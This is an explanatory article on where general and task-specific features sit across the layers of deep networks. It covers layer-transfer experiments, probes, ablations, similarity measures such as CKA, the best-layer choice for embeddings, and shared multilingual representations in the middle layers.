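# General and task-specific features across the layers of deep networks, and how far early learning persists

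## Layers, features and the ways to measure what a layer holds

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of processing steps called layers. A training algorithm, not a programmer, determines what each layer does by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. Researchers have long tried to find out which layers hold features that many tasks can use and which hold features specific to the task the network was trained on. Most networks in use go through several rounds of training, so anyone who wants to reuse or correct one also needs to know how much of its early learning remains at the end, and in which layers.

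### From input to output

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) studied an image classifier with eight layers. Its input is a grid of pixel values. The first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid and records how strongly each one matches at each position. These numbers are the layer's activations. Most of the filters respond to edges or blobs of colour. Each subsequent layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The eighth layer has one output unit per class, and the network predicts the class whose unit has the highest value. A layer's depth is its position in this stack, with early layers near the input and late layers near the output.

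In a plain stack of this kind, layer five receives only layer four's output. Many later networks add residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write such a layer as $x \mapsto x + r(x)$. The layer computes only the correction $r(x)$, and the residual connection carries $x$ forward unchanged.

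The transformer, the design behind current language models, has residual connections throughout. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers. Every layer then makes two additions to these vectors. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

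$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector before any layer has acted. Because the terms are summed, what layer 3 adds is still available to layer 30 unless something in between cancels it. An experimenter can also delete one layer's term without disconnecting the input from the output.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as a fur texture or the fact that a noun is plural. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of all of a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires the activation both to predict the property and to have a causal effect on what the network does. Much of the evidence about layers meets only the first requirement.

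### Three senses of "general", two of "early"

Yosinski and colleagues call features learned on task A general to the extent that the network can use them for task B. Generality in this sense is a relation between two tasks, so a feature that transfers from dogs to cats might not help with trucks. Work on language models often uses "general" for a feature that responds to many kinds of input, such as a single direction that represents negation in English, French and Chinese. The word can also mean that a feature reappears in a second network trained from a different random start. Barez and colleagues divide this last idea into weak universality, where independently trained networks learn the same algorithms, and strong universality, where they learn the same internal representations. They find better support for the weak form; recent studies have found that the similarity scores used to support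 the strong form are fragile.

A feature can be general in one of these senses but not in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, trained image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 units, two such networks had only about ten dimensions in common. This matches the number of classes, which suggests that the shared dimensions encode them. If so, these features recur across training runs but are highly task-specific. In the same study, only the early layers of CIFAR-10 networks resembled those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The unqualified term "general feature" is best kept for a feature that is useful for tasks other than the one the network learned it on.

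"Early" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to a layer's position in the network or to a period of training. "Early features are general" could be a claim about either, and evidence for one reading does not support the other, because in ordinary training every layer starts to change at the first step and may go on changing until the last. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, separated the two by saving copies of a network during training and comparing every layer of each copy with every layer of the finished network. Barez and colleagues report that features for surface properties of words form before features that work across languages. This finding is only about time and does not show at what depth either kind ends up.

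Language model training is divided into pretraining, midtraining and post-training. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the network learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Midtraining is shorter and uses selected data. Post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of a trained text, image or speech network on new data.

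### Four kinds of evidence

The direct way to test whether a layer's features are useful for another task is to reuse them in a network trained on that task. Yosinski and colleagues copy the first $n$ layers of a network trained on task A, freeze them, add new layers on top and train only the new layers on task B. If the hybrid does as well as a network trained on B from the start, the features at layer $n$ are general, at least with respect to B. If it does worse, the features may be specific to A, or the cut may have separated neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other during training (co-adaptation), and the new layers failed to restore that dependence. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the copied layers come from a network trained on B itself, where any loss cannot be due to a change of task.

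A linear probe takes less computation. The experimenter records the activations $h_k$ that labelled inputs produce at layer $k$, then trains a simple classifier, $\text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, to predict the labels from them. The network itself does not change; Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth, with one tiny reversal. The class becomes easier for a linear classifier to pick out in later layers, even though no layer can add information about the picture that the input lacked.

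Probe results need baselines. Alain and Bengio also probed a small handwritten-digit network before any training, and the probes' error still dropped from 8% to 2% as the input passed through layers of random weights. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may be detecting the identity of particular words. A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a layer lacks a property because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the property may be present in a form that no linear classifier can recover.

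A larger problem is that probes can recover information the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. Such a network treats patches of the image as tokens and adds one extra token, from which it takes its answer. Huang and Chang probed the tokens for the count, then tested whether the network used them by copying a token's activation from the run on one image into the run on another and checking whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but when a shape appeared in both images, copying its activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from one to two. These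 results come from a single network trained on artificial images.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also finds this gap in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks down a probe for true and false statements into separate features. The features that weigh most in the probe and those that most affect the model's behaviour overlap by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that weighed heavily only in the probe and 1% for random ones.

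That removal is an ablation: take a component out, or replace its activations with a neutral value such as their average, and see what the output loses. Barez and colleagues score the loss as

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without the component}}{\text{performance of the intact network}}$$

so a drop from 80% correct to 20% gives 0.75. Unlike a probe, an ablation can show that the network depends on something. It doesn't show that the something is stored there and nowhere else. The component may only relay what other layers worked out, or hold one copy among several. Redundancy also produces false negatives. If two attention modules carry the same fact and either is enough, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs everything, and an experimenter who tests them singly will conclude that neither matters.

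Similarity scores measure how alike two layers, from the same network or different ones, organise the same inputs. They require no labels and no damage to the network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, tabulates how close every pair of inputs lies in each layer and then compares the two tables. SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, keeps only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each layer, rotates and stretches the two sets of directions to line them up as well as possible, and then averages the correlations between them.

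Centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith and colleagues, is close kin to RSA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers, one row per input and one column per neuron, with each column shifted so that it averages zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Four pictures are enough for an example:

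| Picture | Layer X, neuron 1 | Layer X, neuron 2 | Layer Y, only neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| black cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| white cat | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| black dog | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| white dog | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Layer X encodes species and colour, and layer Y encodes only species. $Y^{\top}X$ is $(4, 0)$, so the numerator is 16. $X^{\top}X$ has two fours on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$, and $Y^{\top}Y$ is 4. The CKA score is therefore $16/(5.66 \times 4) \approx 0.71$. Tripling the values of the colour neuron lowers the score to 0.11, because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variation, even though species is exactly as easy to read from layer X as before. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that rescaling or duplicating features changes the raw score even when two networks compute the same function.

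CKA became popular because it was much better than its rivals at matching corresponding layers across separately trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and matched each layer to its most similar layer in another copy. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA at best 15.1%, though all the measures did reasonably well on transformers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues later found weaknesses in CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), they reported fairly high scores between the early layers of a properly trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although their filters looked nothing alike. Kornblith and colleagues had reported much lower similarity to untrained networks, so a comparison of early layers needs an untrained network as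 a baseline. Davari and colleagues also showed that moving one input out of tens of thousands far enough can lower the score drastically. And they retrained a network to make its first and last layers look similar by CKA, while its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%.

### An inference in four claims

Results of these kinds have fed a line of reasoning that sounds plausible from end to end:

1. General features lie in the early layers, and task-specific ones in the late layers.
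2. The network learns the general features first.
3. Later training changes only the late layers.
4. So what a network learns early in training cannot be corrected later.

The first three each have a respectable source. The usual source for the first is Yosinski and colleagues, and for the second it is Raghu and colleagues, who found that layers near the input settle into their final form before most of the layers above them. For the third, Davari and colleagues mention 2021 work by Ramasesh and others, which used CKA and found that when a network moves on to a new task, forgetting occurs mainly in the deeper layers.

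The connections between the claims need as much checking as the claims themselves. The first claim is about depth and the second is about time, so they support each other only if the features that form first are also the ones nearest the input. The third describes what later training usually does, while the fourth is about what any later training could do. A layer that barely changes under ordinary fine-tuning might change a good deal when someone deliberately trains it. How much a layer appears to change also depends on the measure. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Ding and others that CKA can miss the removal of directions with little variation, even when the removal clearly reduces what a probe can read. A layer can therefore appear unchanged by CKA after fine-tuning and still have lost information that mattered.

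## Moving layers between image classifiers

The claim that general features lie in the early layers and task-specific ones in the late layers goes back to a 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues. Researchers already knew the pattern. Image networks learned edge and colour-blob filters in their first layer so reliably that researchers who got anything else suspected a bug in their code, and the last layer had to be specific to its task. But nobody had measured where in between the change happens, or whether it is sudden or gradual.

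### Two halves of ImageNet

The material was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Yosinski and colleagues split the classes at random into two groups, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 pictures. They trained an eight-layer network of a design called AlexNet on each half, which gave them baseA and baseB. For every cut-off $n$ from 1 to 7 they then built hybrids of copied and new layers and trained them on B, in four versions:

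| Network | Source of the first $n$ layers | What the copied layers do during training on B |
|---|---|---|
| AnB (transfer) | baseA | stay frozen |
| BnB (control) | baseB | stay frozen |
| AnB⁺ | baseA | learn with the rest |
| BnB⁺ | baseB | learn with the rest |

A3B, for instance, has three frozen layers from baseA and five new ones.

BnB is the control for co-adaptation. The baseB network classified 62.5% of its test pictures correctly using exactly these lower layers, so if BnB does worse, the features can't be the cause.

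The loss from moving layers between tasks then splits into two differences in accuracy:

$$\text{baseB} - \text{AnB} = \underbrace{(\text{baseB} - \text{BnB})}_{\text{lost co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{(\text{BnB} - \text{AnB})}_{\text{specificity}}$$

At $n = 7$, only the output layer is new. baseB scores 0.625, B7B is nearly back at that level at roughly 0.62, and A7B scores roughly 0.545. The last two values are approximate because the results appear as plots. A7B's total loss relative to baseB is about 0.08, of which about 0.005 comes from lost co-adaptation and about 0.075 from specificity.

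In the middle of the network, by contrast, B4B and B5B did clearly worse than baseB although the task had not changed, and this drop accounts for most of the accuracy that A4B and A5B lost. Overall, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. The control networks therefore place most of the specificity in the last two layers before the output. Without them, the drop in accuracy starting at layer 3 would have suggested that features become task-specific there.

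The subtraction assumes that cutting baseA at layer $n$ hurts performance as much as cutting baseB there. That seems reasonable for random halves of one dataset, but less obvious for tasks that have little in common.

### Distant tasks and random weights

Classifying one random half of ImageNet is very similar to classifying the other. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half gets six or seven of them, and a network trained on either half learns something about cats. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one group (551 classes) and natural things in the other (449). With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random halves.

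A reviewer objected that the authors had chosen this split by hand. Yosinski and colleagues replied that they had little choice, because the only two large groups that do not overlap in the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels are artefacts, with 522 classes, and organisms, with 410. They placed only the remaining 68 classes themselves, putting pizza with the man-made things and volcanoes with the natural ones.

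The 25 points are harder to interpret than the 8. The results for this split include no BnB control, so we can't divide the loss as before. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) points out that there were no fine-tuned versions either, so we can't tell whether further training would have closed the gap.

Even so, features from the distant task worked much better than random weights. When the frozen layers had random weights, accuracy dropped quickly over layers 1 and 2 and was near chance from layer 3 on. Earlier work by Jarrett and others had found random filters almost as good as learned ones, but in networks with only two or three learned layers and on a much smaller dataset. I would not read too much into the near-chance results, because the network with three random layers failed to train at all and might have trained with other settings.

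### A benefit that outlasts retraining

Copying layers from another task gave better accuracy than training on B from the start only when the copied layers could go on learning. Averaged over all seven cut-offs, these AnB⁺ networks were 1.6 points more accurate than baseB, and those with at least five copied layers were 2.1 points more accurate. Yosinski and colleagues had not expected this improvement, because transfer normally helps when the new dataset is small, and B had 645,000 pictures.

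Training time is the obvious suspect. An AnB⁺ network inherits layers from 450,000 training steps on A and then trains for another 450,000 on B, twice as many as baseB. But BnB⁺ had the same double training, all of it on B, and the reported averages put it only 0.2 to 0.4 points above baseB. AnB⁺ was still ahead of it by 1.4 points over all cut-offs and by 1.7 with five or more layers kept. The extra accuracy must come from having seen A's pictures. In effect the network had twice as much varied data, and 450,000 steps in which every weight was free to change did not erase the advantage. (Early training can also do lasting harm, as later experiments with blurred images found.)

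The experiment does not identify which effects of pretraining persist. Useful features may persist, but pretraining also leaves weights of a convenient size and adapts the network to low-level statistics of images. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tried to separate feature reuse from low-level statistics by cutting the target images into blocks and shuffling them. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* summarises other analyses that compared the finished networks. Networks that started from the same pretrained weights ended up close together, with similar features and similar mistakes, while those that started from random weights ended up far apart. Fine-tuning therefore seems to keep a network in the region around its pretrained weights.

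The slight advantage of keeping more layers had a large influence on practice. It became standard to copy everything except the output layer, whatever the new task. Later repeats of the random-halves experiment, with better-chosen training settings and target datasets of different sizes, found no general advantage in keeping more layers. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, tested the habit on Inception v4, a much deeper network pretrained on ImageNet. They moved it to four small datasets and measured accuracy in per cent:

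| Target dataset | Trained from scratch | Frozen features, new output layer | All layers fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, last block also reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 67.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| Describable Textures | 66.8 | 74.6 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.7 | 64.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 88.8 | 59.9 | 93.8 | 93.6 |

Discarding the last pretrained block helped on objects and textures but made no real difference on cars and aircraft. Plested and colleagues suggest this is because the best learning rate for objects and textures was about ten times lower than for cars and aircraft. Small steps preserve the lower layers, which is desirable, but change the old upper layers too little for them to specialise in the new classes, a problem that new upper layers avoid.

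### General for which task?

The features in the frozen-features column are the same in all four rows. On everyday objects they scored 16 points higher than a network trained from scratch, but on cars they scored 28 points lower. The generality of Inception v4's last hidden layer can therefore be judged only relative to a target task.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, had already found something similar on a larger scale. Across 16 network designs and 12 datasets, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations. But for Inception v4 the gain was only from 92.7% to 93.3% on cars and from 88.8% to 89.0% on aircraft. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, so a shortage of them can't explain the small gain. The main thing missing from ImageNet is labels that distinguish one car model from another. The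 aircraft result is less solid, because Plested and colleagues got 93.8% from the same design with different pretrained weights and settings.

Training settings also affect how well frozen features transfer. Kornblith and colleagues found that four common choices in training Inception networks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but changed how well the last hidden layer transferred by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. A late layer can therefore be more or less task-specific even when the design, data and depth are fixed.

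Layers can transfer better in one direction between two datasets than in the other. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, moved layers between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs. Features learned on the CIFAR pictures worked better for house numbers than features learned on house numbers worked for the CIFAR pictures. Fayek and colleagues attribute this to the ten digits being a narrower set of classes. The comparison isn't quite even, since they had about 598,000 training pictures of house numbers and only 45,000 in each CIFAR set, so the layers still learning after a transfer had far more data when the new task was house numbers.

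Fayek and colleagues also tried two speech tasks, recognising speech sounds and recognising emotions, with two different network designs. Transfer got gradually worse with depth, and the curves were similar for both designs. From this they conclude that the pair of tasks matters more than the architecture. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) uses the same protocol to check a measure of generality based on SVCCA.

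Unlike these experiments, which train on one task and then the other, Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, trained AlexNet on two tasks at once and estimated how much each unit contributed to each. One network sorted pictures into 15 broad categories and 234 narrow ones. The other sorted the same pictures into the narrow categories and also read short text labels printed over them. In layers 2 to 5, the two related tasks shared units much more evenly than the unrelated ones. In layer 1 of the second network, there was less sharing than Scholte and colleagues had predicted. They guess that reading text needs little beyond horizontal and vertical lines. If so, the generality of even edge filters depends on the second task.

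### Medical images

Medical images are a demanding test of transfer because they look very different from ImageNet's, yet medical researchers routinely start from networks trained on ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and scored them by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. ResNet-50 reached 96.4% starting from random weights and 96.7% starting from ImageNet weights. A network one-twentieth the size reached 95.8% either way. With only 5,000 training images, the benefit of ImageNet weights grew to 2.4 points for ResNet-50, but two smaller networks gained 0.3 points or less.

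The *Transfusion* experiments compared each layer before and after medical training to find where the networks were reusing features. Pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting point than randomly initialised ones only in the lowest two layers or stages, which fits the 2014 result. But the first layer of ResNet-50 changed little even when it started from random weights, and traces of the random filters were still visible after training. In a small network, by contrast, training erased some of the pretrained edge filters. An early layer can therefore persist simply because the network is large enough that training doesn't need to change it, so its persistence doesn't prove that its features are useful.

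Copying only the scale of the pretrained weights, without their patterns, sped up learning considerably, so some of the benefit of pretraining did not come from reused features. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) separates these two effects layer by layer. On large medical datasets, convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image, gained nothing from the pretrained weights beyond their statistics, at any depth. Vision transformers did depend on reused features, mostly in their early layers.

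With linear probes, the best depth can depend on whether the target is the network's own task. In *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions* (2021), Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues trained 93 networks, each to predict a different property from retinal photographs, such as age, blood pressure or whether the eye is the left or the right. They then probed 19 layers of every network for all 93 properties, using about 164,000 probes in total. When the target was the network's own task, probe accuracy levelled off or kept rising towards the output. For other targets, it usually peaked in the middle layers. Height was easier to predict from networks trained on sex or blood testosterone than from the network trained on height.

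This doesn't contradict the finding that layers 1 and 2 transfer best. A1B has seven trainable layers above the copied one, and these can learn whatever the new task requires. A linear probe has no layers above it, so it works better on layers that have already computed much of what the task needs. Edge filters transfer without loss, but they compute very little of that. All 93 networks had started from ImageNet weights, so some of the useful features in the middle layers may have been there before the retinal training.

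The best layer to probe also depends on the data. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) finds that in a ResNet-18, the best layer for corrupted CIFAR-10 images is often not the best for CIFAR-100 images with the same corruption. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) attributes the weak performance of vision transformers' final layers to the difference between pretraining and target data.

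## Reusable features in the middle of current models

People now often reuse a large model by running it on a text or picture, saving one layer's activations as a vector (an embedding), and passing that vector to a search engine or a small classifier, without training new layers on top of the model. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the best layer to save usually lies somewhere between the middle of the network and the end. The usual default, the last layer, is often the wrong choice, even though it benefits from all the processing before it.

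### Thirty-two text tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test on language models. It scored embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 English tasks, such as sorting customer queries, grouping scientific papers by topic and judging how similar two sentences are. Two of the models, Pythia and Llama 3, are transformers that predict the next token from the ones before it. Mamba also predicts the next token, but it carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. BERT learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. LLM2Vec is a version of Llama 3 retrained to produce embeddings.

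In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), choosing the best layer instead of the last raised the average score of a small Pythia model from 49.8% to 53.3%, of a small Mamba from 46.9% to 50.9%, and of LLM2Vec from 64.7% to 66.8%.

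The number of tasks on which another layer beats the last one is weak evidence by itself. The small Pythia has 24 layers, so if they differed only by noise, the last would score highest on only about one task in 24. The size of the gains is better evidence, and so is a repeat of the test on larger next-token models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on the same 32 tasks peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, 10% to 20% above those of early and late layers.

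### Compression at mid-depth

To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads out the tokens of a text. Let $Z$ hold one row of activations per token, and let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$, which give the amount of activity along each of the layer's main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to one. The matrix-based entropy, in the version they mostly use, is

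$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With two directions and shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is $0.095 + 0.230 \approx 0.33$. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of directions, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second. Low entropy therefore means that a layer has concentrated the tokens along a few directions.

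It does not mean that the layer has lost information. The four cat and dog pictures that illustrated CKA show these two cases, with pictures in place of tokens. Layer X, with one neuron for species and one for colour, has shares of 0.5 and 0.5. Tripling the colour neuron's output changes the shares to 0.1 and 0.9, but species is as easy to read from the layer as before.

In Pythia, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the output. This dip develops during training and is deeper in larger models. In BERT, entropy stays high throughout, with only mild changes in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. On their account, a next-token model filters out non-local detail in its middle layers, and there is less need for this in a model that sees the whole text at once.

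In tests on images, ViT (trained on labels), BEiT and MAE (trained to reconstruct hidden patches) and DINOv2 (trained to give altered copies of a picture similar features) all classified ImageNet pictures more accurately the closer the probe was to the output. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as Pythia predicts the next token, had both the entropy dip and its peak accuracy in its intermediate layers. This suggests that the dip isn't caused by something peculiar to text.

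I find this convincing evidence that the type of data doesn't explain the dip in entropy, but less convincing evidence that the training objective fully explains it. Mamba also predicts the next token, and its entropy curve is fairly flat, so the architecture must matter too. Intermediate layers also outperform the last one in Mamba and BERT, so a model can have this advantage without a strong dip.

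Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a more mechanical cause. In many next-token models, the vector for the first token of the text suddenly becomes thousands of times larger than usual. They prove that the largest share is at least $M/(M+R)$, where $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the others' squared lengths. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 1. The largest share is then at least 0.9999, and the entropy is below 0.002 whatever directions the other vectors point in. When the researchers removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

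So the dip mostly reflects one oversized token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think that compression helps embeddings, because it occurs at about the same depth as the best embeddings. The depths don't match exactly in Evo, a model of DNA sequences, where the oversized activations appear at layer 11 but *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends taking embeddings from layer 10, just before the compression fully sets in.

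### A vision model with a different best layer for each task

Some of the clearest evidence that no single layer is best comes from a vision model built at Meta. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer transformer on 5.4 billion captioned pictures, and then on 22 million videos. They used a contrastive objective, which trains the model to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings, and a picture and a different picture's caption dissimilar ones. This objective does not include locating objects within the picture.

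Bolya and colleagues froze the network and trained a suitable output module on one layer at a time. The best layer was 47 for answering questions about pictures through a language model, 44 for marking out regions, about 40 for detecting objects, 39 for estimating depth (the distance of each point from the camera), and 32 for tracking objects through a video. Only layer 32 is near the middle in the ordinary sense, but the output layer was not the best for any of these tasks.

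The comparison models were AIMv2, which learns by generating captions, and DINOv2, which uses self-supervised training. Researchers generally believed that captioning produced the best features for language tasks and that self-supervised training produced the best features for spatial tasks. The table gives each model's best layer and, after the semicolon, the score of its last layer. The bottom row shows a retrained version of Perception Encoder.

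| Model | Tracking (higher is better) | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, 50 layers | 56.8 at layer 32; 42.8 | 41.5 at layer 44; 38.6 | 0.249 at layer 39; 0.309 |
| AIMv2-3B, 24 layers | 54.7 at layer 13; 29.3 | 41.6 at layer 20; 31.9 | 0.311 at layer 16; 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g, 40 layers | 58.5 at layer 40; 58.5 | 48.7 at layer 37; 48.4 | 0.279 at layer 27; 0.290 |
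| Perception Encoder after spatial alignment | 61.5 at layer 50; 61.5 | 49.3 at layer 49; 48.9 | 0.262 at layer 46; 0.275 |

The original Perception Encoder looks poor at tracking when judged by its last layer. Its best layer comes close to DINOv2 on tracking and beats it on depth estimation, but is seven points behind on segmentation. On language tasks, its intermediate layers match AIMv2 or come close to it.

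DINOv2 also complicates the explanation based on next-token training. It was not trained to predict the next token, yet its depth estimates were best at layer 27 of 40, and its ability to read text in pictures peaked mid-network and then dropped. Its ImageNet accuracy, however, rose all the way to the output. Bolya and colleagues observe that the late decline is weaker when a task is closer to what the model was trained for. That rule fits more of the evidence than the distinction between next-token and other objectives, including the probe results on retinal photographs.

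The attention patterns also explain where tracking performance peaks. Up to layer 32, each patch of the picture attends mainly to its neighbours. From layer 33 on, a few background patches collect information about the whole picture, and every other patch attends to them. The tracking test only matches patches between video frames, with no trained module on top, so it can't use this global information, and its results worsen as local detail is lost. Detection and depth estimation have trained modules that can use the global information, and their best layers come later.

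Alignment tuning is further training meant to make the good intermediate features available at the output. For language tasks, Bolya and colleagues discarded the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a small Llama model, and trained the combination on 70 million samples of pictures, documents and videos. Afterwards, the last remaining layer performed best in every category they tested, including locating the object that a phrase describes. The training mix had no data for that task, so the ability must have come largely from features that were already there.

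The spatial version uses two teachers. One is the model's own frozen layer 41, which the last layer learns to imitate while most of the picture is hidden from it. The other is SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects, whose masks show which patches belong together. Imitating layer 41 alone was enough for detection, depth and segmentation, but not for tracking. SAM alone improved tracking but made the last layer worse at the other tasks. With both, the last layer's tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5.

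Saying that the training "moved" features to the output is only roughly accurate. Segmentation performance ended up well above anything in the original network, so the training must have added something. The best depth error got slightly worse, from 0.249 to 0.262.

### A shared middle across languages

The middle layers of language models are also where researchers most often find features that are general in the other sense, responding to the same meaning in many kinds of input. In 2024, Wendler and others studied Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English. According to the summary in *LangFIR* (2026), they found that intermediate layers map text into a concept space aligned with English, and later layers shift towards the tokens of the output language. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, likewise found language-specific features mainly near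 the input and output.

The model may translate everything into English and process it there, or its middle layers may hold a space of concepts that is merely biased towards the most common training language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a test on a GPT-2 model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Sharing between languages still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Middle layers can therefore share representations across languages without a dominant training language, at least in a small model.

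Two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, show a similar pattern. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared sentences with their translations in each model and checked whether the same sentences were neighbours in both languages. The overlap between English and Italian, Dutch, Japanese or Korean peaked in the middle layers. Causal evidence comes from Dumas and others (2025), who, according to *LangFIR*, separated the concept from the language by copying activations from one run into another.

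The middle layers of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B still carry information about which language a sentence is in, according to *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026). Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed a centre point for each language. If a layer held only meaning, the three versions of a sentence should lie equally far from a given centre. Even in layer 8, about 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. A linear classifier trained to tell some 200 languages apart scored 0.91 in layer 1 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) and never fell below 0.88.

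Both sets of results can be true. The model needs information about the language when it writes its answer, and residual connections can carry a language label through the middle layers alongside the shared concepts. A test for neighbours with the same meaning detects the concepts, while a classifier trained to identify the language detects the label. The classifier doesn't show whether the middle layers use the label or only pass it along. Martins and Dunn accept that language-neutral concepts may exist in these layers, and suggest describing layers by how strongly they express language.

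The pattern is less certain near the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) split the same Llama model's activations into many rarely active features. Features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine or more languages were in the early to middle ones.

Some of this generality extends beyond translation. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models short patterns built from two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA. In the middle layers, CKA between the two vocabularies rose, and a linear probe trained to identify the rule in one vocabulary worked better on the other. At about the same depth, the most recent input word became harder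 to decode.

### Comparisons with the brain

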